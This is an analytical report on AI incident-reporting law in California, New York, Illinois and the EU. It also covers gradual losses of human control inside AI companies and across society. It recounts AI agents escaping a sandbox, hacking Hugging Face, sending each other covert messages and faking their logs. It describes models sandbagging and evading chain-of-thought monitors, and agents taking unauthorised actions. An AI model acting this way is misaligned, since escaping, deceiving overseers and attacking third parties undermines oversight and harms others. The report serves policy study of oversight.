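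By September the legislature had changed all of this. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), explains that the bill's supporters narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The changes included limiting some incidents to those that "actually result in harm" and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. The analysis does not separately list the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct", which may have attracted little notice among so many edits. One change, lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50, broadened the bill.

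Read literally, the July draft covered events too minor to report. Its weights clause included an engineer who opened a file without permission, and its deception clause included any attempt to evade monitoring, however feeble. But the legislature could have excluded these cases without requiring an injury, for example by limiting the weights clause to outsiders who copy a model. According to the law's findings, its purpose is to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Requiring an injury before the theft of a model must be reported serves that purpose badly.

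New York also started with a broader trigger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required developers to report four kinds of event if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm": a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, unauthorised use of the model, and the critical failure of a technical or administrative control. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and it did not have to result from a single incident.

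Of all these texts, the original RAISE Act comes closest to covering the agent whose reviewers fell behind. The agent's unauthorised actions were behaviour that no user had requested, and the collapse of the review could have counted as the critical failure of an administrative control. The developer would still have needed evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which the growing backlog of unreviewed actions might have provided. However, the act used the word "incident", so the developer could have argued that a backlog did not qualify.

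New York enacted the bill on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass an amendment negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amendment repealed the original text and adopted California's four kinds of incident and its definition of catastrophic risk. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

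### Where New York and Illinois differ

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) reports that Illinois adopted the same four incidents in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dunne thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated. Their triggers differ mainly in when the reporting period starts and how long it lasts.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
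|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
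| Reports go to | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the "reasonable belief" standard, together with the shorter deadline, as one of the main differences between New York and California. The standard matters most when the cause of an injury is uncertain. Suppose a hospital patient is injured on 1 March, and the developer has good reason by 2 March to suspect that an intruder altered its model. Its engineers confirm this on 10 April. In New York and Illinois, the report is due by 5 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered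 the incident only on 10 April, which would make the report due by 25 April. From 2027, most large developers will have to meet the shorter deadline anyway, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state.

A shorter deadline makes developers report the same events sooner, but it does not add new kinds of events. The developer needs less proof, but it must still have reason to believe that someone has been hurt, that a catastrophe has happened, or that a deception has materially increased the risk of one. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same gap. Its more distinctive requirement, a yearly independent audit from 2028, is separate from the reporting trigger.

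Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, see the convergence as more important than the differences. Companies have one set of definitions instead of three, but the public gets little more coverage from three reporting systems than from one, because an event outside California's trigger will usually fall outside the other two.

Widening California's definition of a critical safety incident would take a new statute. The state's Department of Technology must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, but only those that decide which models and companies the law covers. In New York, the office can write its own rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. It could try to require reports of stolen weights before anyone is hurt, or a regular count of minor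 deceptions. Developers would probably object that an office cannot restore by regulation what the legislature just removed. The New York statute's own examples of additional requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident, are also more modest than either of those.

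## Did the triggers catch the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

California's trigger missed the best-known break-in. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into another company's systems. The state's emergency office later said that SB 53 did not require a report. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack, but the AI Act is unclear about whether it had to.

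### How the agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, so the test would show their full ability. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. The agents ran on at least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

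The agents found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, might store the test answers, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions, stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

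In August, OpenAI published a report on the attack, as did METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups it had given access. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the main findings were that the agents had left each other secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The outside researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation had worked. It is therefore unclear when OpenAI knew enough to act, which would also determine when a reporting deadline started to run.

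Other break-ins soon came to light. In July, Anthropic said its Claude models had escaped from test environments and entered three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta disclosed a similar escape. Bastians and Herbosch describe two incidents involving OpenAI that happened earlier but became public later: the RubyGems incident in May and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

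KQED warned in July that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and other developers did not mean their models had never escaped, and Meta's disclosure soon proved the warning right.

### The four conditions of SB 53

Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident do not apply because they require harm that did not occur. They doubt that the fourth, deception, applies.

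The weights clause does not apply because nobody was injured. It also fits the event poorly, since the attack came from models OpenAI was running itself, not from a stolen or altered copy.

The catastrophe clause comes closer. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and either one is on SB 53's list of causes. Only the amount of harm falls short, because no one was hurt and the financial damage was far below the $1 billion that SB 53 requires.

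Few people would deny that OpenAI lost control of its agents, at least for a time, but the loss-of-control clause does not apply because it requires a death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also counted financial or property damage, so Hugging Face's cost of responding to the intrusion might have met the requirement under that version.

The deception clause is the only one that could have required a report. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and noted that the agents could be seen as simply using every available means to solve the task. The findings about secret messages and faked logs make that view much harder to defend. OpenAI could still argue that the agents meant to fool the test's scoring and not the company's monitoring, but developers rely on activity logs to monitor their agents.

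The exception for evaluations is also disputed. KQED says that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading, because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a sandbox, not to find out whether agents would deceive their developer or attack a real company. The exception would better fit an earlier case, in which a researcher challenged a version of Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back.

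The last requirement is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest part to satisfy, because an attack with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But hundreds of agents cooperated, without human direction, to attack a company that had no part in the test, and SB 53 lists a larger attack of that kind among its catastrophes. Within a month, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own (Fortune, 2026). This suggests that the risk was rising, but SB 53 requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increase.

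The answer may therefore depend on what OpenAI believed beforehand. The episode should have raised its estimate a great deal if OpenAI had thought such an attack nearly impossible. But if it had already expected its agents to try something similar, the estimate would hardly have moved, and OpenAI could say that the increase was not material. On this reading, a developer would have less to report if it had been more worried about its models.

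Arnold and Llerena object more generally that a developer often needs an investigation to know whether these conditions hold, even though reports are meant to prompt investigations. The state might not have learned much from a report anyway, because SB 53 requires few details and OpenAI voluntarily published more.

### How California's officials responded

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the faked logs, which are directly relevant to the deception clause. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not explain why this one was exempt.

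Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Reports are confidential and the reporting threshold is high, so it is hard for anyone outside Cal OES to know.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong, but thought there was more work to do. By September he was more critical of the compromise behind it, and told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the attack. New York's original RAISE Act suggests how a broader trigger could have worked. The agents had acted on their own, without a user's request, and the sandbox, a technical control, had failed. OpenAI would still have needed evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a broader trigger would have made a report more likely but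 not certain.

Governor Newsom did not concede that his veto of SB 1047 was a mistake. His spokesperson said SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including some measures from the vetoed bill, such as a "kill switch" for shutting models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Wiener praised the order and said his 2024 framework was still guiding policy.

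The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did not need a report to act. He announced an investigation over the summer and sued OpenAI in November, seeking to hold it legally responsible for its agents' attacks.

### Whether EU law required a report

The agents' behaviour easily counts as an "incident or malfunctioning" under the EU definition, but the attack must also have led to one of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). The definition does not require deception, catastrophe or a loss of control.

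Two of the outcomes are easy to rule out. Nobody died or was hurt. A site for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure, and any disruption would be hard to call irreversible, since Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. Serious harm to property is more debatable. The financial loss was limited, and it is unsettled whether copying a company's data harms its property at all.

Whether the attack met the fundamental-rights trigger depends on what data the agents took, which was not public when the attack became known. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether they had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. Taking the personal data of many Europeans might have breached data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right, but the Commission's draft guidance would also require the interference to be significant and large in scale. If the agents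 took only test answers, the trigger would not apply.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could claim this exemption for its unreleased model, though its claim for GPT-5.6 Sol would be weaker. The AI Office could also argue that the test was no longer confined to a laboratory once the agents reached another company's servers.

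Bastians and Herbosch would resolve such doubts by interpreting the rules for general-purpose models according to their aim. This would make it easier to require a report of an attack like this one, but harder for a company to tell in advance exactly what it had to report. They also want stronger incentives for voluntary reporting. They see the Hugging Face case as a warning about the EU system, not as proof that it works. They also point to the Australian breach, because OpenAI has not disclosed whether the AI Office received a report of it.

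### The proposed repairs

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information.

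The word "could" would cover near misses, so no injury would be needed. But OpenAI limits the proposal to attacks on third parties' confidential information, so it would not cover an agent that deceived only its own developer, however serious the deception. OpenAI also asks only for a duty to monitor, and the legislature would have to add a duty to report what the monitoring finds.

Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) is broader on loss of control. It told the Government Operations Agency to consider a definition of critical safety incidents that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those that large developers had recently reported. Such a definition would probably solve the Hugging Face problem, but it would be based on the incidents that happened to come to light in 2026, and future incidents may be different.

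UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, to 16 November, and Newsom announced it two days later. It recommends wider reporting of safety incidents and a 48-hour deadline for critical ones, down from 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for expanded reporting but does not give the new definition. The agency's report also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors.

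The shorter deadline would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case without a wider definition of a reportable incident. If OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 21 July, the day of its announcement, a 48-hour rule would have moved the deadline from 5 August to 23 July, but only if the attack was reportable. A shorter deadline also would not help with the agents that, according to Newsom's order, worked "undetected for months" to hack other companies, because the time limit starts only at discovery.

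None of these recommendations is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, when members can introduce new bills. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that safety advocates support the recommendations. The industry persuaded the legislature to narrow SB 53 in 2025 and may try again, although OpenAI would now have to explain opposing a change it had partly requested.

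Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on which information is most likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. That would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking or biology, and failures of a company's security, as well as model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. They argue that a wide definition is reasonable as long as the report is short, and that regulators could save narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. They would also let an agency adjust the list by regulation, because an event that is surprising now may be routine in two years.

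Such a list could still produce too many reports, since developers see unexpected behaviour all the time. The agency would need to decide which surprises must be reported, and companies would contest its choices. But an unnecessary two-paragraph notice is a much smaller problem than learning about a break-in only because the victim noticed it.

The table shows how SB 53 and the two proposals with known wording apply to four cases. Some of the answers are judgements because nobody has drafted the amendments yet.

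| Case | SB 53 today | OpenAI's request, if reporting is added | Newsom's order, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
| Agents use a dormant German wiki as a message board | No, by the state's reasoning | Probably not, as no confidential information is known to be involved | Probably |
| An outsider steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No, because no model did it | Not clearly |
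| Blocked attempts to escape become 100 times as common | No | Arguable for each attempt, but not for the rise | Unlikely |

Neither proposal clearly requires reporting the theft of model weights. This omission is easier to fix because a theft is a definite event, but the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 have drawn attention away from it.

### What a longer list of events would still miss

The break-ins of 2026 were sudden events, though some took weeks or months to become known. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim, a date and an identifiable group of agents. It went unreported in California because the law required more harm, or clearer evidence of risk, than the attack produced. Lawmakers can correct that by lowering the threshold or adding escapes and break-ins to the list of reportable incidents.

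The same correction would not help with a change that no one can point to as an event. In a hypothetical example, a developer runs a million tests a month. Its agents at first try to leave the sandbox in 1 test in 100,000, or 10 times a month, but after two years of new models they try in 1 test in 1,000, or 1,000 times a month. If the sandbox stops all but 1 in 2,000 attempts throughout, the expected time between escapes falls from about 17 years to two months.

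If the amended law required a report whenever an agent escaped, the developer would send nothing until the first escape, which might come early or late in the two years. If the law also covered blocked attempts, the state would receive 10 notices in the first month and 1,000 in the last. The agency would see the trend only if someone there counted the notices, knew how many tests the company ran and compared the months. No single notice would be more alarming than the ones before it, and the law would not require anyone to respond to the increase.

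Hugging Face also had its own records and a reason to check them, so the attack would have become public even if OpenAI had stayed silent. But the rise in blocked attempts has no outside victim, and only the developer has the figures.

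## Which gradual losses of control inside an AI company would go unreported?

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily published some figures of that kind in September 2026. They concern slow changes inside AI companies that could weaken human control. Models take more small unauthorised actions, people check less of what models produce, AI takes over AI research, and models' reasoning becomes harder to read. Companies can also loosen their own safety rules one step at a time. Any of these changes could continue for years without a legally reportable event, and any of them could be harmless.

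Most of the measurements are self-reported, and outsiders cannot check them. The main exception is a study of code review in which outside researchers analysed a software company's records.

### Small unauthorised actions become more common

Small acts, such as an agent trying to open files it shouldn't, can build up just as blocked attempts to escape a sandbox can. As the company runs more agents, its monitor blocks more attempts, and staff start to treat the blocks as routine. The company then relies on the monitor to catch thousands of attempts instead of a few, so any weakness in it matters more.

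Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic figures showing that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total and nearly 700 a day. Some of these blocks were probably false alarms. One month's figure cannot show a trend, but Anthropic plans to publish these measures regularly, so one may become visible later.

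OpenAI's figures are harder to compare because it counts alerts instead of blocks. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate alert, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which covers rare behaviour such as coherent scheming.

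The best evidence on the trend in misbehaviour is encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released on 3 September, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the total number of flags also depends on how many tasks the model does. If the number of tasks tripled while the rate per task halved, the company would see 50% more flags.

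Blocked actions fall below the severity threshold in both the EU and California, and most involve no deception. A company therefore has no duty to report them, whether it blocks 21,000 a month or 210,000.

OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour, and disclosed six at once, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. These reports help explain what went wrong in each case, but readers cannot tell whether such behaviour is becoming more common without a count of all cases and of the tasks they came from.

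### Human review thins

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and examines 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before accepting. The company is not a frontier developer, but its experience shows what can happen when AI writes most of the code.

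The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

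The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Commented reviews therefore grew only with the number of reviewers, and the rest of the growth in pull requests went to silent approvals and automated review. If the volume and review figures have the same baseline, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

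He and colleagues found no sign that quality fell suddenly. The share of changes that the company later reversed declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They caution that these measures miss some defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. The company's target, merged pull requests per engineer, measured the extra output but not the loss of review.

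Anthropic describes a similar pressure in *When AI builds itself*. It says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this overstates the gain in productivity. It also says that human code review has become "a new bottleneck". Anthropic does not publish the share of changes that a person reads, so its figures cannot show whether review has thinned as it did at the software company.

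Machine review may fill much of the gap. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes at Anthropic. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past human engineers and caused past incidents on its chatbot site. However, if Claude both writes and checks the code, it may overlook the same kinds of mistakes in both roles.

Another of Anthropic's measures is hard to interpret. Its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, which Anthropic treats as evidence that Claude's code works, but staff would also intervene less if they were watching less closely. Another Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, and only sessions that needed no corrections count, so inattentive staff could raise the success rate. Anthropic may still be right, since it has other evidence of improvement,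 such as Claude's better results on a fixed test of making code run faster.

People read very few of the transcripts that monitoring flags. Mint reports that a second system, which checks agents' work afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 to humans. That is one in 2,000, and the share would halve if flags doubled and reviewers still read 50. In one case that Anthropic disclosed, Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later, according to a news summary on Webull, a trading platform. The refusals may have been harmless or even sensible.

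A drop in how much AI output people review falls outside the EU definition of an incident, because the AI system is still working and only what people do with its output has changed. In California, even after an injury, an investigator would have to show that a reviewer would have noticed the fault. That is difficult because people also missed faults when they reviewed nearly everything.

### AI research passes to AI

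Anthropic uses a prototype called the R&D Automation Index to measure how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

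Mint reports that Claude led under 1% of the measured work at Anthropic in February 2026 and 26% in August. At least 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI either collaborates closely with people or leads. Claude did none of the work at level 5. Anthropic based the index behind these figures on internal records such as Slack messages, and notes in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models made the ratings. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

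People inside an AI company could lose control by handing tasks to AI one after another, each for a good reason. They might let AI run the experiments, then design them, then interpret the results. Each step would get more research done but leave staff with less practice in the work they supervise. One Anthropic employee told colleagues that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one remark, but it illustrates how a person can supervise work without understanding it.

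Claude's judgement has improved on one test that Anthropic devised. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. A separate Claude model preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already good, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time, so human supervisors still add a great deal.

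Anthropic writes that if models build their successors, today's rare cases of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended) could become more frequent and less understood "until we lose control of them". It adds that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell whether this is happening.

Critics doubt the company is anywhere near that point. Tom's Hardware notes that *When AI builds itself* does not separate progress due to AI from progress due to computing power, data and human research. It also quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the piece a "bait and switch" because it shows faster coding under human direction, not a system that improves itself. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Anthropic itself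 has found no sustained doubling of its pace.

These are good reasons to doubt a runaway acceleration, but they don't settle whether people keep control. A company could hand most of its research to AI and progress at the same speed, for example because computing power limits how many experiments it can run. Its staff would still understand less about how the next model was developed.

Anthropic also reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research in one week of July, and about 12% of that used for research that AI carried out. The Business Times notes that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

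When a company hands research over to AI as planned, no incident occurs, because the model has not malfunctioned, the company wanted the result, and nobody has been hurt. If the share of research that Claude leads rose from 26% to 90%, Anthropic would still have no event to report.

### Models' reasoning becomes harder to read

Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers run automated monitors over this text to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave. This monitoring works only if the text reflects what the model is doing.

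OpenAI says Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra can control the text better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes commit sabotage unnoticed. Forkast reports that a measure of models' control over their own chain of thought rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. OpenAI's model card calls the loss of monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

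OpenAI gives reasons not to be alarmed. Its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text. A model that could conceal its intentions is not dangerous if it has no bad ones, but developers use the chain of thought partly to find out whether it does. The evidence that Astra is well behaved therefore becomes weaker as its reasoning becomes harder to read.

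The change may also spread to other companies. Fortune reported that Astra uses "looped" Transformers, which can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

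Suppose each new model is slightly harder to interpret than the last but performs better on other safety tests. A company could justify each release, yet after five releases its monitors might no longer work. The failure has no specific date and causes no injury by itself, so it meets neither the EU definition nor the three conditions in SB 53 that depend on harm.

### Companies loosen their own rules

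In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

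In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that if only cautious companies slow down, less cautious ones may catch up and leave everyone less safe. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This argument for a conditional pause is reasonable, but any company can use it at any time, because some competitor will nearly always be close behind.

One revision does not establish a trend, and Anthropic has also made new commitments. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that in September the company repeated its plan to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own staff. A fair judgment of whether Anthropic has become stricter or looser would weigh both changes.

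A series of smaller revisions would be harder to notice. Suppose a company's policy requires staff to read one in ten of the transcripts that its monitor flags. When the number of flags doubles, the company changes the rule to one in 20, and it halves the fraction again after each later doubling. After four revisions, staff read one in 160. Each revision keeps their workload the same and has a sensible explanation, and the company never breaks its own policy.

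California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public can see each major step, at least when the policy being changed is part of that framework. But the developer does not have to compare the new version with the first one or get an official's approval, so it can lower the standard the law holds it to by loosening its own commitments.

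The incident rules don't apply when a company decides to change its policy. The EU definition concerns the malfunction of an AI system, and all four of California's conditions concern what happens to a model or what a model does.

### Where California's deception clause could still apply

Only SB 53's deception clause could require a report before one of these changes causes harm, and the developer would have to discover something different in each case.

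| Change | What the developer would have to discover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| More small unauthorised actions | An agent hid such actions from the developer during ordinary work | One small hidden action may not show a material rise in catastrophic risk |
| Thinner human review | A model misled reviewers about what its code does | Reviewers who no longer read the code are unlikely to discover it |
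| AI research passes to AI | A model falsified a safety test of its successor, or did badly on purpose | The developer must tell deceit from ordinary error |
| Reasoning becomes harder to read | A model hid its intentions from a monitor in real use | The text that would reveal the deception has become less reliable |
| Looser company rules | Nothing would qualify | The clause covers deception by a model, not by a company |

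A falsified safety test would probably be the strongest case for reporting. Safety tests are one of the developer's controls, and if the falsified result covered a dangerous ability, such as designing weapons, the link to catastrophic risk would be fairly direct. A hidden attempt to open a file would be a much weaker case unless the developer found many such attempts and considered them together.

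OpenAI's findings about Astra do not qualify because the company told the model to evade its monitors, and the clause excludes that kind of test. If Astra evaded them unprompted during ordinary work, the exclusion would not apply, and OpenAI would have to decide whether the behaviour showed a material increase in risk.

The clause also becomes less useful as monitoring gets worse. Suppose a model deceives its developer 100 times in a year and the monitor catches 80 of them. Its successor does so 200 times, but the monitor catches only 60 because the successor's reasoning is harder to read. If every discovered case were reportable, reports to Cal OES would fall by a quarter even though the actual number of deceptions had doubled.

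### Can an event trigger tell a harmless trend from a dangerous one?

The companies can reasonably argue that these trends are harmless. They wanted AI to write more code and do more research. OpenAI monitors outside use of Astra whenever the model works with tools, and reports that Astra behaved better than Sol in most areas it tested. Anthropic rated the overall risk from automated research as very low in its February 2026 Risk Report because its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

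That rating rests on thin evidence, however. METR explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They are well informed and may be right, but they were judging their employer's models. The rating also covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and Anthropic made it when Claude led under 1% of the research.

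Event triggers respond in the same way to dangerous and harmless trends, which is a reason for concern even if no one has shown that the trends are dangerous. Suppose two companies each cut human review to one change in five. At the first company, automated reviewers catch every serious fault that people used to catch. At the second, they miss one kind of security fault, and 30 such faults accumulate over a year. Neither company has to report anything that year. If an intruder later exploits one of those faults and people are hurt, the law may then require the second company to report.

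An event trigger can distinguish a dangerous trend from a harmless one only after the dangerous one has caused a reportable harm. That delay may be acceptable if the first harm is small, because the company can report it, investigate and restore the reviews. It is not acceptable if the first harm is very large, or if the company has by then lost the staff who could do the reviews.

Most of the published measurements would not distinguish the two companies either. Both would report that people review 20% of changes, which does not show how well they review them, just as the share of research that Claude leads does not show how well people supervise it. To learn whether control still works, a company could plant known faults in its code and count how many its reviewers catch, which would distinguish the two companies within weeks. He and colleagues recommend a less demanding approach, in which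 organisations set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and keep track of what people no longer review.

The loss of readable reasoning is less ambiguous because it removes a way of checking the model, whether or not the model behaves well, even though it may be a side effect of a design that companies want for other reasons. Event triggers matter least for changes to published policies, because anyone can read both versions and object. They matter more for blocked actions and human review, which outsiders can follow only if the company publishes its figures.

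## Which gradual losses of control across society would go unreported?

If employers, newspapers and public agencies each hand part of their work to AI, each sees only its own part, and most have no duty to report it. Nobody holds records that would show a whole society gradually losing control, whereas an AI company that is slowly losing control of its systems at least has such records for itself.

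Several researchers argue that people could lose control in this way without any AI system attacking anyone. They offer arguments and scenarios, not observations, and they disagree about whether the process ends in an event, which matters for reporting.

### How people could lose control without an attack

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. Persuading Bob to vote for Alice is easy to measure, so a computer can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder to measure, because someone first has to understand what a good answer would be. Christiano expects machine learning to serve easily measured goals much better than hard-to-measure ones, because it makes trial and error far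 more powerful.

Society would then increasingly pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want. For example, a police force would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems became more complex, people would need AI to make these corrections, and that AI would also pursue something easy to measure. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would work against any large attempt to fix the problem.

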